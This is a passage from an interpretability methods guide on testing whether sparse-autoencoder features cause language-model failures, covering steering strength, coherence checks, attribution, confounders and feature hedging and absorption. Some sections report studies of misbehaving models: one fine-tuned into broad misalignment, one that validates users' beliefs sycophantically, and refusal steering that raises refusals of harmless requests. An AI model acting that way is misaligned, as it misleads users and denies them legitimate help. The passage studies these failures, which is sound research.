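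The effect of strengthening features can reverse as the multiplier increases. The post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes an experiment that strengthened 4,697 transcoder features on a prompt about an unknown person named Batkin. (A transcoder is a close relative of an SAE.) These features were active on a matching prompt about Jordan but not on the Batkin prompt. The probability that the model would answer "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 12.5% at a multiplier of 2, then fell to 1.6% at a multiplier of 5. Someone who had tested only the higher multiplier would have concluded that these features suppress the answer.

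The average effect can also rise with strength when many individual effects do not. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, strengthened features by one, two and four standard deviations on multiple-choice questions. They measured how much this changed the gap between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. The average size of the change grew from 0.164 at one standard deviation to 0.268 at four, so four times the strength had only 1.6 times the effect. The change grew at every step in 51.8% of feature-prompt pairs, compared with 46.6% for random features. Three values in random order would be ascending a sixth of the time, so strength clearly mattered, but hardly more for the chosen features than for random ones.

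A strength curve also offers many chances to pick a flattering point, which is why the final estimate needs fresh prompts.

### Checking that the text stays coherent

Cho and colleagues varied the strength of features that make Gemma-2-2B refuse harmful requests. They also measured how often the model refused harmless ones and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Strength, relative to the default | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Correct on MMLU |
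|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

At double strength, the model stopped responding coherently. Wrongful refusals fell from 36.7% to 6.5%, which would look like a recovery if the test included only harmless requests. MMLU accuracy barely changed, probably because a multiple-choice answer takes only one letter. A coherence check therefore needs responses as long as those in the actual test.

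Compared with no steering, steering at the default strength raised refusals of harmful requests by 14 points and refusals of harmless ones by more than 19. This looks more like a general tendency to refuse than the targeted improvement in safety that Cho and colleagues describe at that strength.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) use explicit rules to detect broken text. They discard a response if it has fewer than five tokens, if one token repeats more than 15 times in a row, or if the unsteered model gives its tokens an average log-probability below −5, which corresponds to a typical probability of less than 1 in 148 per token. The repetition rule is needed because a probability check can miss a loop such as "school school school", which is easy to predict once it has started.

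These rules removed about 24% of the responses at one layer. Discarding that many can distort the failure rate. Suppose the model fails 60% of 40 hard puzzles and 10% of 60 easy ones, or 30% overall. If steering's only effect is to break the responses to 24 of the hard puzzles, the failure rate among the remaining 76 drops to about 21%, so steering appears to help. It is safer to report broken text as a separate outcome and give the failure rate both with and without it.

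### What a rise in failures shows

If strengthening the feature causes more failures than strengthening random features does, the feature can cause the failure. This doesn't show that it caused the model's original failures. The feature may have been inactive on those prompts, or too weak to matter. Strengthening it a lot can also change the answer through dormant pathways, which are parts of the model that normally have no influence on the answer.

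Many features may be able to produce a given behavior if strengthened enough. Khan and colleagues looked for the lowest strength, up to 20, at which a feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They found such a strength for 88 of 100 features in one layer of Gemma-2-2B and for all 300 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team had selected features that were more active on safety-related prompts and that affected the output, so the high success rate is unsurprising. They steered no random features for comparison, so it is unclear how many unrelated features would also have raised refusals as much.

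To connect a steering result to the original failures, the researcher should record the feature's level on the prompts that failed, steer to that level on similar prompts without the property, and ablate the feature on the original prompts. For example, if the feature's level is 8 on the failed puzzles but steering causes failures only above 15, the feature probably didn't cause the original failures.

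### OpenAI's attribution study

Steering every feature and grading the responses is impractical when the SAE has millions of features, so researchers first need a shortlist. In earlier work, a team at OpenAI made one by comparing a model before and after harmful fine-tuning, then steered with the features whose activation had changed most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that these features need not cause the behavior. Fine-tuning can greatly change the activation of a feature that has little effect on the responses in question, while a small change in an influential feature may matter more. The comparison also requires a second, closely related model that behaves well.

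Their alternative estimates what would happen to a response if each feature were set to its average. Let $L$ be the negative log-probability of the response, so a larger $L$ means a less likely response. Let $x_t$ be the activations on token $t$ of the prompt and $\bar{x}$ the average activations over many prompts. The method measures a feature by the projection $x_t \cdot d_j$, which is how far the activations point along its direction. The effect of mean ablation is

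$$\Delta L_{j,t} = L\big(x_t\cdot d_j \leftarrow \bar{x}\cdot d_j\big) - L\big(x_t\cdot d_j\big)$$

where the arrow means that the average value replaces the actual one. Computing this exactly takes a separate run for each feature, and OpenAI's SAEs typically have 2 million. The approximation uses the gradient $g_t$, which gives the rate at which $L$ changes as the activations change. Mean ablation moves the projection by $(\bar{x}-x_t)\cdot d_j$, and $L$ changes by $g_t \cdot d_j$ per unit of movement. Multiplying the two gives the attribution:

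$$\delta_{j,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_j)\,\big((x_t-\bar{x})\cdot d_j\big) \approx \Delta L_{j,t}$$

Suppose the projection is 8, its average is 2, and the rate is −0.05. The attribution is then 0.3, so ablation should multiply the response's probability by $e^{-0.3}$, or about 0.74. One gradient calculation is enough to compute the attributions of all the features.

This first-order approximation assumes that $L$ changes at a constant rate between the actual value and the average. If the rate changes a lot, the estimate can be poor. Using projections is another simplification, since a feature can receive an attribution on a token where the SAE's encoder would leave it inactive.

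To focus on one behavior, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt, one showing the behavior and one not. For each feature, they averaged the attribution over the prompt's tokens and subtracted the value for the response without the behavior from the value for the response with it. They then steered the model with the 100 features with the largest differences and used GPT-5 to grade the new responses.

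The researchers tried this on two models. The first had been trained to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned in unrelated areas; it provided 35 pairs. The second sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, and provided 148 pairs. In both cases, they weakened each feature in the misbehaving model and strengthened it in a separate, well-behaved one. The set chosen by attribution contained more features that changed the behavior than the 100 chosen by activation difference, and its average effect was larger. Many of the effects were outside the typical range for random features.

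The same feature came first in both lists. Strengthening it in the well-behaved models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature tested. The texts that activated it most strongly were political arguments, but steering with it produced aggressive and inflammatory responses, so the researchers call it the "provocative" feature. A label based only on those texts would probably have mentioned politics, giving someone looking for the cause of excessive agreement with users little reason to pick this feature.

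The comparison with random features makes it unlikely that general disruption explains these results. However, a feature that makes a model write violent rhetoric will raise almost any misalignment score. The case that the feature also caused the original failures would be stronger if the steered responses failed in the same way as the unsteered ones, for example by giving calm but wrong medical advice.

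The design also limits what the attribution can find. Within a pair, the prompt is the same, and the model computes its activations on the prompt before writing anything. The factor $(x_t-\bar{x})\cdot d_j$ is therefore identical for both responses, and the whole difference comes from the gradients:

$$\delta_{j,t}^{\text{bad}}-\delta_{j,t}^{\text{good}} = -\big((g_t^{\text{bad}}-g_t^{\text{good}})\cdot d_j\big)\big((x_t-\bar{x})\cdot d_j\big)$$

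A large value means that the feature makes the bad response more likely, relative to the good one, on a prompt that can produce either. It doesn't show which prompts fail, and prompts on which the model always fails provide no pairs, although they may matter most. The rankings by failure rate described earlier compare prompts but give no evidence of influence. The ranking can therefore suggest a feature, and attribution can check whether it makes failure more likely on the prompts where it is active.

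### Features that predict success or knowledge

CorrSteer records each feature's highest activation while the model writes its response, correlates that activation with success, and tests the features with the highest positive correlations by strengthening them. Its results for Gemma-2-2B depend heavily on how many features it strengthens.

| Test | No steering | Best single feature | Best feature in each of 25 layers |
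|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, correct answers | 52.2% | 53.0% | 55.5% |
| Social bias questions with no clear answer, correct answers | 59.5% | 62.4% | 62.1% |
| Harmful requests, refusals | 46.6% | 46.6% | 73.8% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 54.4% | 53.6% | 40.3% |

The feature that best predicted refusal had no effect on refusals by itself. In another version of the method, the researchers tested the best feature in each layer separately and kept those that improved results on a validation set. For Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of 31 features passed on harmful requests, but only 5 of 31 on a harder version of MMLU. These counts may be too high, because a feature with no effect can pass by chance.

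Steering raised the model's score on MMLU, but much of the original failure may have been a failure to answer in the right format. The unsteered model scored 55.4% when the researchers forced it to answer with one of the four letters, almost exactly the average score with steering. Cho and colleagues disagree, because the model still scored 55.1% when steered only with features unrelated to formatting. But those features could also make the model more likely to reply with a letter.

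The control with random features scored 6.3% on questions where guessing gives 25%, so the random features must have stopped the model from giving usable answers. Doing better than this control therefore shows little. Random features that leave the answer format intact would be a better comparison.

The researchers also tried subtracting features that correlate with wrong answers, which is closer to what someone investigating a failure would try. Subtracting the strongest one left MMLU accuracy unchanged. Subtracting one in each layer cut accuracy from 75.4% to 12.2% on social bias questions whose text contains the answer. The researchers suggest that these features are often inactive on questions the model gets right, so subtracting a fixed amount only adds noise there. Ablating an inactive feature has no effect, so this result doesn't show that ablation would fail too.

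*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper by Vicentino, reports a clearer null result. Earlier research had found features in Gemma-2-2B that separate people and things the model knows from those it doesn't, and *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* notes that interventions on them had causal effects. Vicentino found a similar feature in Qwen3.6-27B that separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814 (guessing gives 0.5). But steering with it had no effect on refusal calibration, which is how well a model's refusals match the limits of its knowledge.

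Vicentino then ablated 200 features together. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than for random sets of the same size, which is normally strong evidence that an effect is specific to the chosen features. According to another model that checked the answers about known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to zero. The remaining responses, presumably mostly refusals, fell from 30% to 23%. A score that only counted refusals could therefore have recorded an improvement while the model was making more things up. The comparison with random sets would not have revealed this error, because it tested whether the effect was specific to those features and not whether the answers were correct.

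The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because in both, a single feature could predict the outcome well but have little effect on it, while groups of features had much larger effects. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found, across several tasks and steering methods, that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best selection method.

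### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues offer an explanation for why a feature can predict a model's behavior without having much influence on it. They distinguish input features, which mainly register patterns in the model's input, from output features, which mainly influence its output. To tell them apart, they first find the 20 tokens that a feature's direction would promote most if fed straight into the model's final step. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear among these 20.

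The output score comes from steering. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," strengthen the feature by a large amount, and find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's predictions. If that token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, they compute

$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it.

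In Gemma-2-2B, one feature that activates on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strengthening it moderately did little, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". A feature for "hair" has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero. Strengthening it by a suitable amount made the model write fluent sentences about a girl's hair. Few features score highly on both measures. Input features are most common in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third.

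Removing features with low output scores improved steering. On a standard benchmark, the researchers report scores nearly three times as high as those published earlier for SAEs. Part of that gain comes from other differences in the setup, because their results were higher than the earlier ones even without the filter. Filtering raised their score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another.

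Ranking features by failure rate selects them by when they are active, so it will often pick input features. A null result from steering one of these is unsurprising, and an SAE at a later layer may offer a better candidate. But the output score is of limited use for failures because it measures whether a feature promotes particular words, and a feature that makes a model lose track of who has the keys might not promote any.

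Some features do connect input and output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) tests a driving system that plans a path from camera images. The researchers edited the images, for example by turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian, and selected the features that changed most. They then strengthened those features without editing the images. Strengthening the features that had risen with the edit tended to increase braking. The same design would suit the names claim, since it selects features by their response to a controlled edit and then checks whether strengthening them changes the output in the same direction as the edit.

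### One feature, different effects

The finding by Hoang and colleagues that features rarely change the output scores in a consistent direction comes from a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, published in July 2026. They removed one feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded the change in the scores of all possible next tokens each time. If $\Delta_i$ is the list of changes in context $i$, the average agreement between contexts is

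$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_k}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}$$

This value is 1 if removal always shifts the scores in the same direction, and close to zero if the shifts are unrelated. It can be negative if the shifts tend to go in opposite directions.

Across three SAEs, 10,632 features involved in recalling which country a city is in had enough data, and only 25 of them had a single shared direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects that varied within a few dimensions. Of 239 features involved in copying or looking up information within the prompt, three had a shared direction. That makes sense for copying, because a feature that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to promote different words. Most of the remaining features fitted no clear pattern, but this is weaker evidence than showing that they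 have none.

All these experiments used one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and they removed features instead of strengthening them. Still, they are a reason to test a steering effect on many varied prompts and to report the results for each kind of puzzle separately.

Strengthening a feature can consistently cause failures even if it raises the scores of different tokens in each puzzle. If the wrong answer is "Omar" in one puzzle and "Mahmoud" in the next, a feature that always promotes the wrong answer will raise a different name each time. This effect would show up in the failure rate but not in the direction of the changes in token scores.

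### Predicting side effects

In 2026, Khan and colleagues tried to predict how a feature will behave before anyone steers with it. They found that features whose directions lie close to those of many other features usually need less strength to change a model's refusal rate. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation between this crowding and the strength needed was −0.55. The likely reason is that steering with a crowded feature also moves the activations along its neighbors' directions. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 6 along one also moves the activations by 3 along the other. The neighbors may therefore contribute to the change in behavior, which makes it harder to attribute that change to the feature being tested.

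Duan predicted two measures of side effects, using 300 features in each of four models. Stability is how similar a feature's effects on the output are across contexts. Collateral change is how many features at a later layer shift noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output. Duan trained a simple statistical model on properties such as crowding and the feature's direct effect on token scores, then used it to pick features that should steer cleanly and others that should not. The table gives the measured results for both groups on new text.

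| Model | Stability, predicted clean vs. messy | Collateral change, predicted clean vs. messy | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.61 vs. 0.54 | 3.49 vs. 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 vs. 0.80 | 0.68 vs. 0.71 | Stability |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 vs. 0.21 | 0.43 vs. 0.45 | Collateral change |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 vs. 0.21 | 0.21 vs. 0.28 | Collateral change |

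The predictions helped in every model, but the problem they helped with and the most informative property varied. Crowding was the best single predictor in GPT-2-small, while in Llama the direct effect on token scores best predicted collateral change. A researcher would therefore have to steer with a sample of features from the same model and SAE before trusting predictions about the rest.

In the two larger models, stability was only about 0.2 even for the features that should have been clean, which fits Hoang and colleagues' results. Screening can help researchers choose which candidate feature to test first, but that feature still needs its own strength curve, random controls and check for side effects.

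## Separating the feature from what accompanies it

Suppose a company finds that a feature labeled "legal language" is among those that best track failure. The company's model fails on 28% of the prompts in which the feature is active and 13% of the others. But legal prompts tend to be long, contain particular words and activate other features, and any of these could explain the difference. The label may also be wrong, or the SAE may have blended two concepts into one feature. Each of these possibilities requires a different check.

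### Length, topic and difficulty

Sorting the company's 1,000 prompts by length as well as by wording might give this table.

| | Plain language | Legal language |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 8% of 400 fail | 9% of 100 fail |
| Long prompts | 31% of 100 fail | 33% of 400 fail |
| All prompts | 12.6% of 500 fail | 28.2% of 500 fail |

Nearly all of the 15.6-point gap comes from prompt length. Among prompts of similar length, legal language adds only one or two points. This comparison, called stratification, takes four steps.

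1. List the suspected confounders before looking at failure rates. Length, topic, difficulty and the dataset a prompt came from are the usual candidates.
2. Measure each one without using the model's own failures. The hard-question problem, for instance, calls for a measure of difficulty such as how often people or other models get the question wrong.
3. Divide the prompts into groups within which the confounder hardly varies. A group of "prompts over 200 tokens" is too wide if its legal prompts average 900 tokens and its plain ones 300.
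4. Compare failure rates within each group, then average the differences. Weighting each group by its number of legal prompts estimates the effect on those prompts, here 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 points.

Matching does the same thing prompt by prompt, pairing each legal prompt with a plain one of nearly the same length and topic. This example has 400 long legal prompts but only 100 long plain ones, so the researcher has to reuse plain prompts or drop most of the legal ones.

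Neither method should adjust for anything that the property causes. If legal language makes the model write longer answers, and longer answers contain more errors, comparing answers of equal length would hide a real effect.

### Choosing features with known covariates in mind

Researchers can also make the adjustment earlier, when they select features. The within-group method of Xu and colleagues could be applied to failures. It uses covariates, which are recorded properties of each text, such as its topic or length.

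1. Group the prompts by their covariates.
2. Within each group, subtract the group's average activation from each feature's activation, and the group's failure rate from each outcome.
3. Give prompts in small groups more weight, so that every group counts equally.
4. Fit a penalized regression to the adjusted data, and keep the features with the largest coefficients.

In the table above, short prompts fail 8.2% of the time and long ones 32.6%. After the subtraction, a failure on a long prompt counts as 0.674 instead of 1, because long prompts often fail anyway. The difference associated with legal language shrinks from 15.6 points to 1.5, so selecting the feature would improve the regression's fit very little.

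Subtracting averages doesn't help when a feature's effect changes direction between groups. For that case, the researchers add interaction terms, which multiply each feature by each covariate so that the feature's effect can differ between groups.

They tested both versions on collections of congressional bills built to differ in known ways. When the relevant topics were rare, the subtraction method's hypotheses scored 0.73 out of 1 for similarity to the right answers, compared with 0.38 to 0.39 for ordinary regression. When the differences reversed between periods, the interaction method scored 0.60 and ordinary regression 0.48. The interaction method was no better than ordinary regression in the first test, probably because it adds many terms that are almost always zero.

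The evidence from real data is more limited. Experts rated hypotheses found only by the subtraction method at 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, and those found only by ordinary regression at 2.5, but there were just five of each. The data were political speeches and mathematics lessons, so the method's value for studying model failures is untested. Xu and colleagues also say that the method doesn't make the resulting hypotheses causal.

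### Editing two properties independently

Editing prompts gives the researcher control over which properties occur together. For length and legal language, this means writing four versions of every question.

1. Choose questions that would make sense in all four versions, such as whether a tenant can end a lease early.
2. Write a short version in plain language and another of about the same length in legal language.
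3. Lengthen both by adding the same background facts, in plain language in one and legal language in the other. The facts must not change the answer.
4. Check the length, the correct answer and the feature's activation in each version.
5. Run all four versions and compare the failure rates question by question.

Suppose 500 questions give these results.

| Version | Failure rate | Feature's average activation |
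|---|---|---|
| Short, plain | 8% | 0.1 |
| Short, legal | 9% | 4.0 |
| Long, plain | 31% | 0.1 |
| Long, legal | 33% | 4.1 |

Lengthening the prompt raises the failure rate by 23 points in plain language and 24 in legal language. Switching from plain to legal language raises it by only 1 point in short prompts and 2 in long ones. The feature does not cause the failures. It is almost inactive on the long plain prompts, where the model fails nearly as often as on the long legal ones, and it is active on the short legal prompts, where the model rarely fails.

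With one response per version, and without the extra precision from pairing, the 95% interval for the effect of length is about 20 to 27 points. The interval for legal language is about −2 to 5 points, so a small effect is still possible.

The design also shows whether one property changes the effect of the other. If the long legal prompts had failed 45% of the time, legal language would have raised the failure rate by 14 points on long prompts and still by only 1 point on short ones. A researcher who edited only short prompts would have missed the larger effect.

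"Length" here means extra background facts, which may distract the model or push the question further from the start of the prompt. Testing other kinds of added text would help separate these two effects. Rewriting a prompt in legal language also tends to lengthen it, so a company deciding whether to rewrite its prompts in plain language should also measure the effect without holding length fixed.

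### A word that triggers the feature

A feature labeled "legal language" may respond only to a word such as "hereby". A researcher can test this by inserting the word into unrelated prompts to see whether the feature activates, then replacing it in legal prompts to see whether the feature stops activating.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large-scale version of this check. Earlier researchers had looked for "reasoning features" by comparing a model's activations on step-by-step reasoning with those on other text. Ma and colleagues used the same approach in 22 configurations across six open models, varying the layer, the reasoning dataset and the ranking method. In each configuration, they selected up to 100 features whose highest activation in a passage best separated reasoning from general web text.

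For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly and inserted a few into web text. The usual dose was three tokens in a 64-token passage, though they also tried short phrases and different positions, eight methods in all. They then compared 500 passages with insertions to 500 without, using Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{inserted}} - \bar{a}_{\text{original}}}{s}$$

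where each $\bar{a}$ is an average activation and $s$ is the standard deviation within the two groups. They called an effect large from 0.8, medium from 0.5 and small from 0.2, and classified each feature by the method that affected it most. The table gives the results for features selected on mathematical reasoning, at one layer of each model.

| Model | Large effect | Medium | Small | Negligible |
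|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 63% | 9% | 18% | 10% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46% | 12% | 19% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8% | 9% | 29% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |

Across the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of the features showed at least a small effect. Additional runs widened the range to 43% to 96%. Chance would rarely produce even a small effect with this many passages, but a small effect leaves most of a feature's behavior unexplained. In the main configurations, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect.

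The insertions could bring activations close to the level that real reasoning produces. In the Gemma-3-12B layer shown in the table, they raised the features' average activation from 417 to 550, while real reasoning produced an average of 558.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

The insertion test left some features unexplained, and Ma and colleagues examined 248 of these from the main configurations. For each feature, they gave Gemini 3 Pro its top tokens and some passages that activated it, and asked what pattern the feature detects. Gemini then wrote text that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning passages to keep their meaning but remove the pattern. Text without reasoning counted as a success if it reached 50% of the feature's highest activation on reasoning, and a paraphrase did if it stayed below 5%. The search stopped after three successes of each kind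 or ten rounds.

One feature was active on a first-person explanation of how many stickers Jane has left after giving 4 of her 7 away. Gemini guessed that it detects "I" together with words such as "first" and "effectively". A description of someone filtering a colony's water supply, written in that style, activated the feature strongly, but an impersonal explanation of the sticker problem did not.

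None of the 248 features met the study's definition of a genuine reasoning feature. This is good evidence that many of them respond to style, but the count of zero depends on a strict definition and some debatable examples. One paraphrase only lists uses of machine learning in healthcare, so it may have dropped the reasoning along with the wording. Another text was meant to contain no reasoning, but it contains a plan for reviewing a novel. Gemini also made the final classification. The study didn't put features with well-established meanings through the same search, so it is unclear how many of those would pass.

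Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why SAEs might favor recurring words. Suppose reasoning adds a fixed cue of size 1 along one direction, such as the word "wait", and variation with a total size of about 1 spread evenly over 100 other directions, or about 0.1 along each. If the directions are perpendicular, the best sparse code for an activation $x_i$ along direction $i$ is

$$z_i = \mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\max\left(|x_i|-\tfrac{\lambda}{2},\,0\right)$$

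With a sparsity penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$, the cue's entry is 0.75, and only about one of the other 100 entries stays above zero. The SAE therefore keeps the word and loses most of what varies between pieces of reasoning. The calculation assumes an ideal dictionary and ignores how SAEs learn one, so it explains the pattern but doesn't prove that real SAEs behave this way.

### The steering test and what the study shows

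In a small steering experiment on Gemma-3-12B, the researchers added each of three features at twice its highest activation on reasoning text. They tested the model on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of four-option multiple-choice science questions.

| Condition | Correct on AIME | Correct on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
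| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large, although the paper's abstract calls these changes minimal. Because 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, the steered model was probably failing to give usable answers. Without lower steering strengths or random features for comparison, the experiment provides little evidence about whether these features contribute to reasoning.

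The study's main lesson is that a feature's label can be wrong even when the feature distinguishes two collections of text. Reasoning text, for example, differs from web text in vocabulary and style as well as in logic. Prompts that a model fails also differ in many ways from those it passes, so a label such as "multi-step reasoning" on a failure-related feature needs the same tests.

A feature that turns out to respond to the word "wait" could still cause failures by affecting how often the model reconsiders its answer, but the claim would then be about that word. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the related point, about choosing controls, that a feature for a grammatical pattern should still activate when the words change, whereas a feature for a particular word may not.

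### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

If the label and the feature pick out different prompts, sorting the prompts by both shows whether failures track the label or the feature. Suppose sorting this way for the "legal language" feature gives these failure rates on prompts of similar length.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Legal language | 40% | 12% |
| No legal language | 38% | 11% |

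Here the failure rate varies with the feature and changes little with legal language. The next step is to read the prompts in the lower left cell. If they are mostly board game rules and assembly instructions, the feature may detect numbered clauses. The original label would then wrongly cover legal texts without numbering and leave out game rules. Prompts that nearly fit the new label, "numbered clauses", such as numbered shopping lists, would test it further.

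Some features have no single accurate label. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes an SAE with 4,096 features, trained on a Google text-embedding model. One of its features responded to mathematical transforms, data transformation, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. An SAE with 131,072 features had separate features for several of these subjects. If all the failures came from questions about electrical equipment, prompt edits based on the label "transformation" could easily miss them.

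### Other features active on the same tokens

The name "Omar" may activate a feature for Arabic names, another for men's names and a third for characters in a story. If features are always active together, the model's failure rate is the same for each of them, even if only one causes the failures. To separate them, the researcher can look for other features that are active on the same tokens, edit prompts so that only one of them is active, and ablate each one alone.

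Ablation, like steering, also affects other features whose directions overlap with the chosen one. If $d_j$ and $d_k$ have length 1, the researcher can avoid disturbing feature $k$ by ablating only the part of $d_j$ that is perpendicular to $d_k$:

$$d_{\perp} = d_j - (d_j\cdot d_k)\,d_k$$

If subtracting $f_j\,d_j$ reduces failures and subtracting $f_j\,d_{\perp}$ does not, the effect came from the shared part, and either feature could be responsible.

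Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran into this ambiguity in *HiPACE* when they steered Pythia-160M, a small language model. They compared directions for general categories, such as fruit, with directions for members of those categories, such as apple. Both kinds of direction raised the score of the category's name by the same median amount, so the researchers attribute the effect to the family of directions as a whole.

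### When the SAE merges two concepts

An SAE with too few features for all the concepts in a model can reduce its error by mixing related concepts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this feature hedging and demonstrates it with a single-feature SAE. A general concept is present in 25% of the artificial examples, and a specific concept is present in a fifth of those and in no others.

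If the feature represented only the general concept, the SAE would never reconstruct the specific one, and its average squared error would be 0.050. Adding some of the specific concept to the feature's direction, about a quarter as much as of the general one, lowers the error to about 0.038. The trained SAE learned roughly this mixture. When two concepts tended not to occur together, the feature for one contained a negative amount of the other, so ablating that feature would add some of the other concept.

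To detect hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 features to an existing SAE and continued training. They also trained the original for the same length of time without the additions, then measured how far the old features had moved along the new directions, beyond what random directions would give. Hedging fell steeply as they increased SAE size from 128 to 65,536 features, but it never reached zero.

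In one case, a single feature added to an SAE came to represent links to CSS stylesheets, the files that control how web pages look. The existing feature that lost the most of the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. Ablating the "rel" feature before the addition would therefore also have removed some information about stylesheets. If that ablation had reduced a model's coding errors, either concept could have been responsible. Repeating the ablation after adding features, or with a larger SAE, would help to tell which.

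*SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that, in artificial data, changing the strength of ordinary correlations between concepts affected SAEs less than changing how much the concepts' directions overlapped. The paper suggests that hierarchies, in which one concept always comes with another, also matter more than ordinary correlations.

Good reconstruction doesn't rule out such problems. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports artificial tests in which three of four SAE designs accounted for 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Recovery can also depend heavily on how many features can be active at once. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an artificial test in which one design recovered 98.4% of the features when the limit was 20 and 23.4% when it was 50. Nobody knows the corresponding figures for language models, because their true features are unknown.

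### When a specific feature replaces a general one

The opposite problem occurs when a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one already represents the same information. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this feature absorption. For example, one Gemma-2-2B feature is active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which has its own feature. Using both features would require two active entries in the SAE. Storing "begins with S" inside the "short" feature requires only one, so the sparsity penalty encourages absorption.

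The researchers exposed the problem in four steps.

1. They trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to detect words beginning with S. Its weights give a direction for the property.
2. They looked for words that the classifier recognized but the general feature missed, such as "short".
3. They ablated each of the other features active on the word and measured how much less the model favored the right first letter. The "short" feature had by far the largest effect.
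4. They removed the classifier's direction from the "short" feature and ablated what was left. The effect disappeared, so the spelling information had come from that direction.

The "short" feature pointed about a fifth as strongly along the classifier's direction as the general feature did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much.

Suppose a feature for Arabic names does not activate on "Mohammed" because that name has its own feature. Puzzles about Mohammed then count as prompts without the feature, which raises the failure rate in the comparison group and makes the difference between the groups look smaller. Ablating the general feature does not change the model's answers to those puzzles. Ablating the "Mohammed" feature might lead the model to solve them, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the problem is specific to one name.

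Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger SAEs and in those that allowed fewer active features, so enlarging an SAE to reduce hedging can make absorption worse. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries inside larger ones, reduce absorption but can make hedging worse.

More recent results suggest that the limit on active features may matter more than the SAE's size. Peng and colleagues found that a 512-feature SAE had a feature that detected 88% to 100% of inputs beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". In an SAE with 2,048 features, the corresponding feature still detected "ah" but only 24% to 39% of the others, which now had features of their own. Detection of the initial "a" recovered in the largest SAEs, and the drop in detection disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active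 features as the largest. This is consistent with sparsity causing absorption, but they studied only embedding models.

HiPACE uses "absorption" for a different outcome, in which specific concepts lose their own features to a general one. If $k$ related concepts are present, representing them separately costs $\lambda k$ in sparsity penalty. One shared feature costs only $\lambda$, plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$, where $\alpha$ is the size of what distinguishes each concept. Sharing is cheaper when

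$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three concepts and $\alpha^2 = 0.2$, this happens when the penalty exceeds 0.3. A failure specific to apples would then show up only as a failure about fruit.

### When the properties cannot be separated

Stratification works only if the data contain enough prompts of each combination, such as long prompts in plain language. If the company had only 10 of those, their failure rate would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points, too large to show whether legal language matters.

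Nearly all Russian text is in Cyrillic, so a feature active on Russian prompts could respond to the language or to the letters. Shruti Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem with sentiment and topic. If the two always change together, the data can't show which of them a feature represents. A larger SAE doesn't solve this, because the two concepts produce a single pattern in the activations.

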